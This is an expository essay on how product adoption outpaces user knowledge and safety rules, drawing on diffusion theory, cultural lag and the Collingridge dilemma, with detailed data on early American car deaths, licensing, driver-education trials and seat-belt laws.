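# When AI adoption outruns user literacy and safety norms: evidence from cars, e-cigarettes, social media and chatbots

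## How adoption, user knowledge and safety rules can move at different speeds

Diffusion is the spread of a new product or practice through a population over time. Sociologists have studied it since at least the 1940s, mostly to find out why useful things catch on so slowly. But a product can also spread so fast that it reaches most of a population before its users know its faults and before anyone has agreed how to use it. A person who buys a car, an electronic cigarette or a chatbot subscription can start using it the same day, but learning where it fails takes longer, and a legislature may need years to write a rule about it. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, reached a majority of working-age Americans in under four years.

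The usual measure of spread is the adoption rate, the share of a population that uses a technology. The rate depends on which population is counted and how use is defined. If the definition is "has ever used", someone who tried a chatbot once and someone who consults one every hour both count as adopters.

### How products spread

The standard account of adoption is Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (third edition, 1983; first published 1962). Rogers observed that the cumulative number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few people adopt at first, then many in each period, then few again because hardly anyone is left to adopt.

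Rogers sorted people by how early they adopt an innovation. By the usual cut-offs, innovators are the first 2.5 percent of eventual adopters, followed by early adopters (13.5 percent), the early majority (34 percent), the late majority (34 percent) and laggards (16 percent). Innovators have to seek out information and tolerate uncertainty, since nobody around them has tried the innovation. Most other people rely on the opinion of someone like themselves who already uses it, and pay little attention to scientific studies of its effects. Rogers describes the late majority as making little use of mass media. If so, published warnings reach these people least, and the safety record of the first users may be a poor guide to what happens once everyone else adopts.

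Five attributes of a product, as its potential users perceive them, speed its uptake:

- relative advantage, or how much better it seems than what it replaces
- compatibility with people's values, experience and needs
- low complexity
- trialability, meaning that people can test it on a small scale before committing themselves
- observability, meaning that others can see the results

*Understanding Diffusion of Innovations*, a practitioner's summary of the theory, gives Rogers's estimate that the five attributes account for between 49 and 87 percent of the variation in the adoption of new products. Blue jeans and pocket calculators became widespread in the United States in only five or six years, while Rogers expected seat belts to take decades. Safety is not one of the five attributes and affects adoption only as far as people perceive it. A product with obvious benefits and hidden faults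 can do well on all five.

Rogers described the curve in words. The usual formula for it is the logistic function:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

A(t) is the adoption rate at time t, K is the ceiling, or the share of the population that will ever adopt, and m is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half its final level. The slope parameter r sets how steeply the curve climbs. The formula assumes that the number of new adopters in any short period is proportional to both the share already using the product and the fraction of eventual users who have yet to start, which is close to Rogers's picture of people imitating their neighbors. Adoption takes about 4.4/r years to rise from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths, which is a little over four years if r is 1 per year and twenty-two years if r is 0.2. Early on, the curve is almost exponential and the ceiling barely affects its shape, so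 a forecaster with only early data cannot tell whether a product will stop at 20 percent of the population or at 90.

Knowledge may follow its own S-curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that use of a product has a ceiling of 80 percent of the population, a slope of 1 and a midpoint in year 4, while understanding of its main faults has the same ceiling, a slope of 0.5 and a midpoint in year 10. In year 6, about 70 percent use the product and about 10 percent understand its faults. By year 10, about 80 percent use it and 40 percent understand its faults. The gap eventually closes, but nearly everyone who will adopt the product does so well before then.

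### Why knowledge, norms and rules come later

User literacy is what users know about how a technology works, where it fails and how to use it safely. Rogers distinguished how-to knowledge, which a person needs to operate a technology properly, from principles knowledge, which explains why it works. People who lack how-to knowledge tend to reject a product or give it up. People who lack only principles knowledge can usually still adopt it, but they are more likely to misuse it. Ease of use therefore has a drawback, because people without the skill to use a difficult product can still adopt one that works at the first attempt.

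A safety norm is a shared expectation about safe use that people enforce mainly by approving or disapproving of one another's behavior. A safety rule is a binding requirement on users, sellers or makers, set by law, a regulator or a professional body. When a driver picks up a phone, a passenger who objects is enforcing a norm, and a police officer who writes a ticket is enforcing a rule. Norms depend partly on literacy, since people are unlikely to disapprove of a habit they don't know is dangerous.

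User knowledge and safety rules both depend on evidence of harm, which can be slow to appear. Some injuries take years to develop, and others are rare. If a fault injures one user in 100,000 each year, a year-long trial with 10,000 people will most likely record no injuries, yet ten million users will suffer about a hundred a year. Even then, someone has to count the injuries, measure how much the product is used, and find a comparison group before the injuries can be attributed to the product. Institutions add further delay because legislatures meet on a schedule, courts must wait for a case, and regulators may first need a statute that gives them authority.

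Safety practices are innovations too, and good evidence for them does not guarantee that people will adopt them. Rogers put many of them in a slow-spreading class he called preventive innovations, which people adopt now to avoid an event that may never happen. His examples included seat belts, insurance and contraception. Because the reward is that nothing happens, even people who see the need and have the means have only a weak motive to adopt them. In surveys from countries such as India and Pakistan, 80 percent or more of parents said they knew about family planning and favored it, but only 15 or 20 percent practiced it. Information alone often had not closed such gaps, but Rogers thought that a "cue-to-action", such as a frightening near miss or a cash incentive, could sometimes do so.

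### Cultural lag, the dilemma of control and the case for waiting

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn named the delay "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture (houses, factories, machines) from adaptive culture (the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material things). He argued that in modern societies material culture usually changes first, and the old customs, laws and institutions persist for years after they stop fitting the new conditions.

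Ogburn's main test was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer for negligence. The employer could argue that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had also been careless, or had been hurt through the fault of a fellow employee. Ogburn thought the law of negligence was tolerable while tools were simple and accidents were few. But by 1870, about 3.5 million men worked in manufacturing, transport and trade. There were no national accident statistics that early, so Ogburn estimated 3,500 deaths a year by applying a later death rate of about one per thousand workers. State laws that compensated workers without a lawsuit came into force only from about 1910, and Ogburn put the lag at roughly half a century.

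Germany had such a scheme in 1884, so ignorance of the remedy does not explain the delay. Ogburn attributed it partly to state legislatures, most of which met only every second year, and often briefly. Also, only one class of workers felt the need for the change, but the whole society had to enact it, including some wealthier people who expected to pay for it.

The theory's weak point is the starting date of a lag, because the year in which a law *should* have passed is a matter of judgment. Ogburn conceded that many supposed lags were matters of argument and opinion. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the idea, attributes its long life to this ambiguity, which let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects the hypothesis altogether, citing among other faults a selective choice of cases and a presumption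 that norms progress. The criticism of the general theory is fair, but it weakens the accident case less, because the long reliance on lawsuits is a matter of record whether or not the law was "due" in 1870.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, asked whether society could act early on a technology's harms, rather than why it acts late. He described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which was largely about how to escape it. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose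 errors they can correct, to keep alternatives available, and to watch for when a technology becomes entrenched. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units that depend on specialized and expensive infrastructure.

Others think the lag is useful. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), Adam Thierer argues that governments should by default let people experiment with new technologies, and that anyone who wants to restrict one in advance should carry the burden of proof. He opposes the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that developers should have to prove an innovation harmless before introducing it. In his account, people resist a new technology, gradually adapt to it and then absorb it into ordinary life, working out norms that no official could have written beforehand. On this view, an early rule prevents the experience that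 would have shown whether it was needed. The first telephone book, in 1878, had to tell people to answer with "Ahoy" and finish with "That is all". In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis called for regulation of public photography, but people fairly soon developed an etiquette for cameras instead.

Thierer does not rule out regulation. The book allows for precaution where a strict benefit-cost analysis supports it, and admits that phones put drivers at risk and that hard problems sometimes need legal remedies. *does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017) treats constraints on innovation as "the last resort, not the first". R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* applies the same position to AI, arguing that experiments should proceed unless there is a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted law should address specific abuses. *Law Proofing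 the Future* (2026) argues that the instinct to legislate is more often than not stronger than the justification for it, though it also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who calls the supposed trade-off between digital regulation and innovation a false choice.

Thierer's examples are mostly about privacy and manners, which limits what they can prove. A person who dislikes a stranger's camera knows it at once and can object on the spot. When an injury builds up slowly, or the victim never connects it with the product, there is no immediate objection from which a norm could form. Thierer also picked episodes in which the fears faded, and Ogburn picked episodes in which the law came late, so neither set of examples can be used to estimate how often a new technology turns out badly.

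Thierer and Collingridge agree more than they appear to on the central point, that people learn what a technology does mainly by using it. They differ over how hard it is to correct a mistake afterwards, which surely varies from one product to the next. The speed of adoption also matters. If a product takes thirty years to spread and evidence of its effects takes ten years to arrive, a minority of the population takes the risk of using it before those effects are known. If it spreads in four years, almost every eventual user takes that risk.

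### Counting the harm

Disputes over whether a technology is becoming safer often mix up two quantities. Exposure is the total amount of use, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is harm per unit of exposure. By definition:

total harm = exposure × harm rate

The invented figures below follow a product through its first ten years.

| Year | Exposure (million uses) | Harm rate (injuries per million uses) | Total harm (injuries) |
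|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 7 | 800 | 3 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 900 | 2 | 1,800 |

Each use becomes safer throughout, but total harm rises until year 7 because exposure grows faster than the harm rate falls. Total harm drops only once growth in use has nearly stopped. To keep total harm constant, the harm rate must halve when exposure doubles and fall by a third when exposure grows by 50 percent. In year 10, the harm rate per use is one-fifth of what it was in year 1, but the product still injures 80 percent more people. An optimist who cites the rate and a pessimist who cites the total can therefore both be right, as they could have been about American car deaths for much of the 1920s and 1930s. Exposure can also keep rising after the adoption curve has flattened if existing users use the product more.

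Collingridge offered a reason to study old technologies when a new one arrives. As Genus and Stirling explain, the knowledge that prevents big mistakes may come from a class of similar decisions, even while nobody yet knows much about the technology in question. Comparing cars with chatbots requires some common scale, and four dates provide a rough one:

- **Common use:** the year in which the adoption rate passed a stated level in a stated population.
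- **Documented harm:** the year in which researchers or officials published credible evidence. Earlier suspicion does not count.
- **First binding national rule:** the year in which a safety rule took effect across the country. Advice, voluntary codes and the laws of single states do not count, though they may matter a good deal.
- **Decline:** the year in which the harm, or the risky use, began a lasting fall.

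The time between common use and documented harm shows how long people used the product without good evidence about it, and the time from then until the rule shows how long institutions took to respond. If a decline starts before the rule, something else must have caused it, at least at first. A decline that starts afterwards is consistent with the rule having worked but doesn't prove that it did.

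Ogburn's accident case shows how untidy the dates can be. Injured workers were suing by 1841 and machine industry was common by 1870, but the national accident estimates Ogburn relied on date from the 1910s. In 1908 the federal government passed a compensation law that covered only its own employees, and by the end of 1921, 42 of the 48 states had passed broader laws. Few of the state laws were in force in 1912, but accident rates in a group of plants covering about a quarter of the iron and steel industry were already lower than in 1907. The frequency of accidents in those plants then fell by about half over the next five years. Ogburn gave the laws much of the credit because they made accidents expensive, but noted that employers also wanted to prevent accidents because they were losing good workers.

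## Automobiles in the United States, 1900 to 1940

The United States had about 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900, 9.2 million in 1920 and 32.5 million in 1940. Until 1937, more than half the states let people drive without passing a state test. According to Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007), about three-quarters of the people killed in traffic in cities in the 1920s were pedestrians. Many of those killed had never bought a car, so everyone who used a street, not only drivers, had to learn how cars behaved.

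### Safer miles and more deaths

The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900 - 2023* (2025) gives vehicles, miles and deaths for every year of the period.

| Year | Registered vehicles (millions) | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 1,174 | 45.3 |
| 1913 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 4,079 | 39.8 |
| 1920 | 9.2 | 47.6 | 12,155 | 25.5 |
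| 1926 | 22.2 | 140.7 | 22,194 | 15.8 |
| 1937 | 30.1 | 270.1 | 37,819 | 14.0 |
| 1940 | 32.5 | 302.2 | 32,914 | 10.9 |

Between 1913 and 1937, miles driven rose about 26-fold while the death rate per mile fell to 35 percent of its earlier level, so yearly deaths rose about ninefold (26.35 × 0.352 ≈ 9.3). At the 1913 rate, about 107,500 people would have died in 1937 instead of 37,819. Keeping deaths at the 1913 total would have required a rate of about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which the country did not reach until about 2001.

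The population grew by only about a third in those years, so an average American's yearly risk of dying in traffic rose roughly sevenfold even as each mile driven became safer. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* puts the peak in 1937, at 30.8 deaths per 100,000 people.

The early mileage figures are reconstructions. Nobody estimated national mileage for any year before 1923, and even for 1923 the National Safety Council's rate is 11 percent below the federal one. Mileage can be estimated from fuel use, but the fuel series in the Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Statistics Summary to 1985* starts in 1919. The figures for 1900 imply an average of 12,500 miles per vehicle, compared with about 5,200 in 1920 and 9,000 in 1937. The 1900 average is hard to believe given the cars and roads of the time.

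Still, the 1913 mileage estimate would have to be badly wrong for the death rate not to have fallen by 1937. The estimate implies about 8,100 miles per vehicle, and the average vehicle would have had to travel about 23,000 miles for the 1913 death rate to be as low as the 1937 rate. The causes of the deaths are much less certain. In the mid-1920s, twenty states did not require anyone to collect crash data, according to the trade magazine Roads & Bridges.

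### Speed limits, registration and licenses

Connecticut passed the first state speed law for motor vehicles in 1901, with limits of 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 on country roads. New York began requiring registration the same year. Most early limits held cars to about the pace of horses. Norton found a median state limit of 10 miles an hour for cities in 1906, and Indiana, which started at 8, had raised its limit only to 10 by 1919. Such low limits removed most of the reason for owning a car, and police found them almost impossible to enforce.

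Massachusetts and Missouri passed the first driver license laws in 1903, but neither state tested ordinary drivers at first. Rhode Island began testing them in 1908, a year after Massachusetts started to examine chauffeurs. The federal table *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997) shows that other states followed slowly. By the end of 1924, 16 of the 48 states had a license law and nine had a test, and by the end of 1937, 41 had a license law and 28 had a test. License laws did not reach half the states until 1931, 28 years after the first, and tests did not reach half until 1937, 29 years after Rhode Island's.

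States that licensed drivers often put off testing them. The median gap between requiring a license and requiring a test was five years, and in Missouri it was 49. South Dakota was the last state to pass a license law, in 1954, and the last to require a test, in 1959.

### Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865

Britain had strict rules for self-propelled road vehicles by 1865, about twenty years before Karl Benz built his first gasoline car in Germany. The Locomotive Act of that year limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of steam traction engines, which weighed several tons, frightened horses and broke up road surfaces. An amendment in 1878 dropped the national requirement for a flag, but someone still had to walk ahead, and the speed limits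 remained, until Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896.

Early British motorists blamed the Act for the lead that French and German car makers had built up by then. Their complaint was reasonable, because a car that must stay behind a man on foot has no advantage over a horse. But the Act could hold back gasoline cars only after they were invented, which limits the possible delay to about a decade. Steam carriage services had already failed in Britain by the 1840s, largely because of high road tolls and competition from railways. American makers also trailed the French until the early 1900s, though they faced no national law of this kind. The Act probably discouraged experiments on British roads, but nobody can say how many cars would have existed without it.

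Britain's early start also did not give it a lasting lead in safety rules. Parliament had written the Act for a different machine and had to write new rules once cars arrived. A 1903 law introduced registration and driver licenses, but Britain did not make driving tests compulsory for new drivers until 1935.

### The Hoover conferences and the Uniform Vehicle Code

In December 1924, Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called a national conference in Washington on traffic deaths. The report of the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1924) put the toll for 1923 at 22,600 deaths and 678,000 serious injuries, and attributed about 85 percent of the accidents to automobile traffic. The American Automobile Association, the National Safety Council, and associations of car makers, taxi owners, railways and insurers helped organize and pay for the conference.

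The delegates wanted every driver to hold a license. New drivers would have to prove that they were fit, knew the law and could handle a car on the road, but people who already drove competently could get a license without a test. Nobody under sixteen or unable to read English would be allowed to drive. The delegates were more lenient on speed. They asked states to forbid any city to set a limit below 15 miles an hour, and warned against restrictive laws that ignored economic needs.

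Neither Hoover nor President Coolidge wanted federal traffic rules. Coolidge told the delegates that Congress could not regulate local traffic, and they limited the federal role to collecting and sharing information. The states' rules differed so much that Hoover claimed he could drive between Washington and New York, carefully following either city's regulations, and be convicted on a dozen counts.

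A committee then drafted the Uniform Vehicle Code as a model for state laws. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Uniformity of Laws and Regulations* (1926) divided it into three acts, on registration and titles, driver licenses, and the operation of vehicles. The code's speed limits were 15 miles an hour in congested districts, 20 in residential districts and 35 in open country. A driver who exceeded them was presumed to be driving unlawfully but could argue otherwise. The code required a test before a first license, but let a state excuse anyone who had driven there satisfactorily for a year.

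Nearly 1,000 delegates, including official representatives of 43 states, endorsed the code in March 1926. It had no force in a state until the legislature enacted it, and by the end of 1930 only six more states had passed license laws.

Hoover offered the delegates some evidence that such laws worked. According to the report of the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1926), he cited a recent study that put the accident hazard 25 to 30 percent lower in states with modern motor vehicle laws. New York had also recorded 10 percent fewer accidents in the first year of its new law, while the national total apparently rose by 5 percent or more. These comparisons are weak because states with modern laws may also have had better roads, more police or more experienced drivers, and New York's result covers one state for one year. Hoover admitted that the effect was hard to measure, and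 the conference's committee on causes concluded that very little was known about why accidents happened.

### How the blame moved to pedestrians

In 1910, American cities already had a norm for street use, and it favored people on foot. Most residents, including many motorists, thought that streets were not for fast driving and that a driver who went faster than a horse was solely responsible for the results. Judges and juries mostly agreed. In 1921, an Illinois judge struck down a city's rule that pedestrians cross at right angles or on crosswalks. In 1923, according to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, a New York traffic judge explained that driving was a privilege the state could withdraw. Posters displayed during city "safety weeks" showed mothers holding the limp bodies of children.

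According to Norton, car makers, dealers and motor clubs set out to replace this norm after a proposed ordinance in Cincinnati alarmed them. In 1923, 42,000 people there, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for the ordinance. It would have required speed governors, devices that shut off a car's engine at 25 miles an hour. A governor is a design measure, a change to the product that protects people regardless of what the user knows. Local car interests paid for a large campaign against the ordinance, and voters rejected it by about seven to one.

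The industry and its allies also promoted the word "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. The word was in print by 1909, but few people used it until safety campaigns took it up. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids handed out cards to tell pedestrians who cut corners that they were jaywalking. In San Francisco, campaigners pulled pedestrians into outdoor mock courts and lectured them in front of a crowd.

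Los Angeles used both law and ridicule to control pedestrians. A traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft an ordinance, which took effect in January 1925. It required downtown pedestrians to cross only at crosswalks and obey signals. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations explained the rules every night. Police then whistled at most offenders instead of fining them, so that passersby would turn and stare. E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club thought ridicule by fellow citizens was far more effective than any other method.

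The industry also tried to influence the press. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major car maker except Ford, set up an accident news service. Newspapers filled in its forms, and the Chamber sent back statistics with its own conclusions about who was to blame. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, who proposed the service, had announced that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. Graham also chaired the public relations committee of Hoover's conferences.

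Norton draws on court rulings, trade journals, safety council proceedings, newspapers and readers' letters. These are good evidence of what the industry intended, because its leaders discussed their plans in print, but weaker evidence of how far the campaign changed people's minds. In five large newspapers, Norton found 119 articles that used "jaywalker" or a related word through 1922 and 124 in 1924 alone, but concedes that the word was still rare. Norton also concedes that nobody can prove car advertising determined the friendly coverage in the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Cincinnati Enquirer*. Both papers may simply have shared their readers' sympathies.

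Earlier historians gave the public a larger role in the change. Scott Bottles concluded that Los Angeles residents had chosen to make room for the car as an alternative to mass transportation. John Rae wrote of an American "love affair" with motor vehicles. Clay McShane, by contrast, stressed an alliance between motoring groups and city planners. If Bottles is right, the Cincinnati vote may have had less to do with the industry's money than with how many people owned a car or hoped to. Both explanations could be partly true. Lefferts admitted that it was not hard to get a "motor-minded" population to accept pedestrian rules.

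Hoover's conferences moved in the direction Norton describes. In 1924 Hoover told the delegates that pedestrians had equal rights on the open streets, and that motorists should drive as if everything else on the road "was born foolish". The 1926 National Conference on Street and Highway Safety asked cities to fine pedestrians who did not use marked crossings, though it also wanted drivers to respect the crossings.

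Thierer expects people who live with a new technology to work out norms for it, and Americans did so with cars. But motorists had trade associations, money and allies in the press, while pedestrians had little organization of their own. The norm that prevailed put more of the duty to avoid a collision on pedestrians, who were more likely to be killed in one.

By the end of the 1930s, the public supported strict rules for both drivers and pedestrians. In March 1939, Gallup found that 89 percent favored strict laws against jaywalking and 87 percent favored strict driver tests with regular physical and mental examinations. Support reached 95 percent for taking licenses away from drunk drivers and 93 percent for uniform traffic laws in all states. Speed governors had 74 percent support, though at 50 miles an hour rather than Cincinnati's 25. Of the ten measures in the poll, only special markings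 for the cars of drivers who had caused accidents fell short of a majority, with 46 percent. Car owners, who made up 56 percent of the adults polled, were nearly as favorable as everyone else. State legislatures lagged behind public opinion. At the end of 1938, 18 of the 48 states still had no driver test and six had no license law.

### What brought the death rate down

The four dates for the car depend heavily on what one counts.

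| Date | Year | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Common use | 1922 | More than one registered vehicle for every ten residents |
| Documented harm | 1913 | Start of the National Safety Council's yearly death count |
| First binding national rule | 1966 or later | Federal safety acts |
| Decline | 1909, 1937 or 1972 | Peak of deaths per mile, deaths per resident or total deaths |

A stricter test of common use, one vehicle for every five residents, would move the date to 1928. Either way, the evidence of harm came first, because injuries caused by cars were easy to see. No binding national rule for private drivers or car makers followed before 1940. Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, dates the signing of the federal safety acts, which led to national vehicle standards, to September 9, 1966. By then, deaths per mile had been falling, with interruptions, for more than half a century.

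The timing of driver licensing does not match the fall in the death rate very well. From 1913 to 1926 the death rate per mile dropped by 60 percent, although by 1926 only 16 states had license laws and only ten had tests. From 1926 to 1937, 25 more states passed license laws and 18 more began testing, but the rate fell by only 11 percent. This comparison is somewhat biased against licensing, because the first 16 states included California, New York and Pennsylvania and so had more than their share of the drivers. Also, where states excused existing drivers from the test, it could affect only new drivers, so any benefit would have built up slowly.

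Deaths then fell by 18 percent in 1938 with almost no change in mileage. Twelve states had passed license laws in the previous three years, which may have helped. But a recession had begun in 1937, and the death rate had also dropped in 1932, when the Depression was near its worst.

Road building probably saved some lives, but divided highways, which did most to separate traffic, came late. Milwaukee County built the first in 1929, and the country had only 1,200 miles of them outside cities by 1937, according to Roads & Bridges. Cheaper changes spread sooner, including stop signs, traffic signals and wider corners that let cars turn without swinging into the next lane. In the 1920s engineers preferred long straight highways, which they thought were safer because they demanded less of the driver, but later research found no support for the idea. Cars also improved, though in 1924 a committee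 of Hoover's first conference still had to recommend that drivers have some device to clear rain and snow from the windshield.

Deaths per mile may have fallen partly because each car met fewer pedestrians per mile, and not only because driving, roads and cars improved. Most of the victims in cities were pedestrians, and the number of people on foot could not grow 26-fold as traffic did. People also learned to stay out of the roadway and stopped letting their children play there. Nobody recorded how much people walked, so this effect cannot be separated from the others.

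Drivers' growing experience fits the timing of the fall in the death rate better than licensing does. In 1916, nearly a third of registered vehicles had been added since the year before, so a large share of drivers must have been beginners. By 1926, added vehicles were about a tenth of the total, and the death rate had halved. After that, the share of beginners had less room to fall, and the death rate declined more slowly. The match in timing doesn't prove that experience was the cause, because cars and roads were changing in the same years. If experience was the main cause, many people died while drivers were learning. Traffic killed about 173,500 people from 1913 through 1926.

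## Driver training, seat-belt laws and vehicle standards

American schools began teaching driving in the 1930s. If experience had made early drivers safer, a good course might give beginners some of it before they drove alone. Later, states required people to wear seat belts, and the federal government required manufacturers to build safer cars. Deaths per mile driven fell by 88 percent between 1940 and 2023, according to the Federal Highway Administration.

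| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 302 | 32,914 | 10.89 |
| 1961 | 737 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1992 | 2,247 | 39,250 | 1.75 |
| 2014 | 3,026 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2023 | 3,247 | 40,901 | 1.26 |

The US death rate per mile driven halved between 1940 and 1966, before any federal vehicle standard. It fell by another 77 percent between 1966 and 2023. Because miles driven grew 3.5-fold over that second period, yearly deaths peaked in 1972 and were only 20 percent lower in 2023 than in 1966.

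Researchers have tested driver training more rigorously than seat-belt laws or vehicle standards. They have studied training in large randomized trials, while the evidence on laws and standards comes mostly from comparing places or periods.

### Driver education

In 1949 a national conference settled on the standard high-school driver education course, with 30 hours in the classroom and 6 behind the wheel. Enrollment in driver education grew from 200,000 students in 1947 to about 1.3 million by 1967 (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009, *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum*). The insurer Allstate began charging trained teenagers less in 1952.

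The discount made sense even if the courses taught nothing, because the teenagers who volunteered for them tended to be more careful already. Early research mostly failed to account for this. In 1964 Allgaier reviewed 30 studies and concluded that trained drivers crashed less, but many of the studies had compared volunteers with everyone else. When Conger and colleagues allowed for intelligence and social class in 1966, the difference in crashes disappeared.

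Congress nevertheless made driver education a priority that year and offered the states matching funds. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then paid for a trial meant to settle the question. It ran in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s and early 1980s and cost more than $4 million. Researchers listed over 1,700 driving behaviors, had experts rate how much each mattered for safety, and built a new course around the important ones.

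They then randomly divided 16,338 students, all of whom wanted a license as soon as possible, into three groups:

- 5,464 took the new course, which lasted over 70 hours and included simulators, a closed track and some night driving
- 5,430 took a short course of about 20 hours, with one hour on the road, that covered little beyond the license test
- 5,444 took no course

The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 15 percent in crash rates. *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project* (Stock, Weaver and colleagues, 1983), the original report, found fewer crashes and violations in both trained groups during their first six months of licensed driving. But that comparison left out students who were not yet licensed, and the courses had affected who got a license and when. Trained students were licensed sooner, and licensed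 students in the untrained group drove more. When researchers counted all students in each group, the benefit disappeared. Lund and colleagues (1986) found that students assigned to the long course had a higher risk of crashing than those assigned to no course.

Training may have made each mile slightly safer, but it also led teenagers to start driving earlier, which increased their exposure to crash risk. The long course did no better than the short one in any analysis, which suggests that the extra 50 hours taught nothing that prevented crashes. Earlier licenses have some value to teenagers and their parents, which crash counts don't measure.

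Later, smaller trials were no more encouraging. In Australia and New Zealand, trained and untrained drivers had similar crash records. In Sweden, learners taught by both professionals and their parents crashed more than those taught only by their parents in the first year, less in the second and about as often overall.

A few results favor driver training. After Denmark introduced a new compulsory course in 1986, crashes fell by 35 percent among the drivers it affected, compared with 17 percent among older drivers. In Oregon, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety compared the records of 94,342 teenagers and found 4.3 percent fewer collisions among those who had taken driver education. The Oregon teenagers were not randomly assigned, so a difference that small could easily reflect which teenagers chose to take the course.

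Louisiana reduced crashes among 15-year-olds by discouraging them from getting licenses. From 1993, the state required 15-year-olds to complete 26 hours of driver training, which cost several hundred dollars, while those who waited until 16 needed only six hours. About a third fewer 15-year-olds got licenses, and crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11 to 20 percent, although crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose.

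Training people who already drive has done no better. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2003) is a review for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. It covers 24 randomized trials with more than 300,000 drivers, most of whom had bad records and had been sent a letter, a manual or an invitation to a class by the authorities. In the pooled results, educated drivers had 0.98 times the crash risk of the others (95 percent confidence interval 0.96 to 1.01), so the true reduction is unlikely to exceed about 4 percent. For crashes with injuries, the ratio was 1.12 (0.88 to 1.41). Many of the trials were of poor quality, and there were signs that unfavorable results had gone unpublished, which would make education look more effective than it is.

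The trials measure what a formal course adds to ordinary learning, because the untrained groups also learned to drive, usually from family or friends. The results therefore don't show that drivers can do without knowledge. Williams and colleagues think formal training adds little because short courses mostly teach car handling, while friends, motives and attitudes shape how teenagers drive afterwards.

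### Seat-belt publicity

Wearing a seat belt takes almost no skill, so promoting it was easier than teaching people to drive. Even so, publicity failed for most of three decades. In 1956 Ford sold a "Lifeguard" safety package, and 14 percent of Ford buyers chose it, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love*. Many customers thought belts were uncomfortable or dangerous, and some believed they would be better off being thrown from the car in a crash.

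In 1971, radio and television stations broadcast public service announcements about seat belts. *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety* (Fleischer, 1972) drew on 22,000 vehicle observations and 2,000 telephone interviews and found that the announcements had little effect on belt use or attitudes.

Robertson and colleagues published a better-controlled test in 1974. They used a cable television system, built for market research, that could send different advertisements to different households in the same community. For nine months, one group of households received seat-belt messages and the other did not. Roadside observers noted whether drivers wore belts and recorded their license plates so the researchers could match cars to households. Belt use was no higher among drivers who had received the messages.

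Waller, Li and colleagues (1983), in *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages*, tested whether repeating a message about crash risk would increase seat-belt use. Volunteers in North Carolina watched or listened to the message, then telephoned 15 times to hear it again. Control groups got a message about exercise and the heart. Observers checked belts as people drove to and from the meetings. The crash-risk messages made no detectable difference to belt use, although volunteers who heard them became more likely to name accidents as a major health problem. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect on belt use.

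In a survey for car makers, which the Marist Poll dates to 1985, 86 percent of Americans already believed that seat belts saved lives, but only 41 percent wore them. This gap fits the pattern Rogers described for other preventive innovations.

More personal prompts may work better. Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, studied 218 young adults who did not always wear a seat belt and randomly assigned some to receive six weeks of automated text messages. At the end, 41 percent of that group reported always wearing a belt, compared with 20 percent of the controls. The difference is large, but it is based on self-reports, whereas the earlier trials used observers who watched the cars.

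### Belt laws

In December 1970, the Australian state of Victoria began requiring drivers and front passengers to wear seat belts where fitted. About 75 percent of drivers whose cars had belts wore them in the first year. In Britain, use rose from 40 percent to over 90 percent when a seat-belt law took effect in January 1983, according to Science Serving Society's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991).

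In the United States, seat-belt use stayed near 14 percent from the early 1970s until December 1984, when New York's seat-belt law, the first in any state, took effect. By the late 1980s, observers in 19 cities found average use of 46 percent, with 50 percent in cities covered by a law and 33 percent in the others. The 33 percent rate in cities without a law suggests that laws do not account for the whole rise, although publicity about other states' laws may have affected people there. By 2012, national use was 86 percent.

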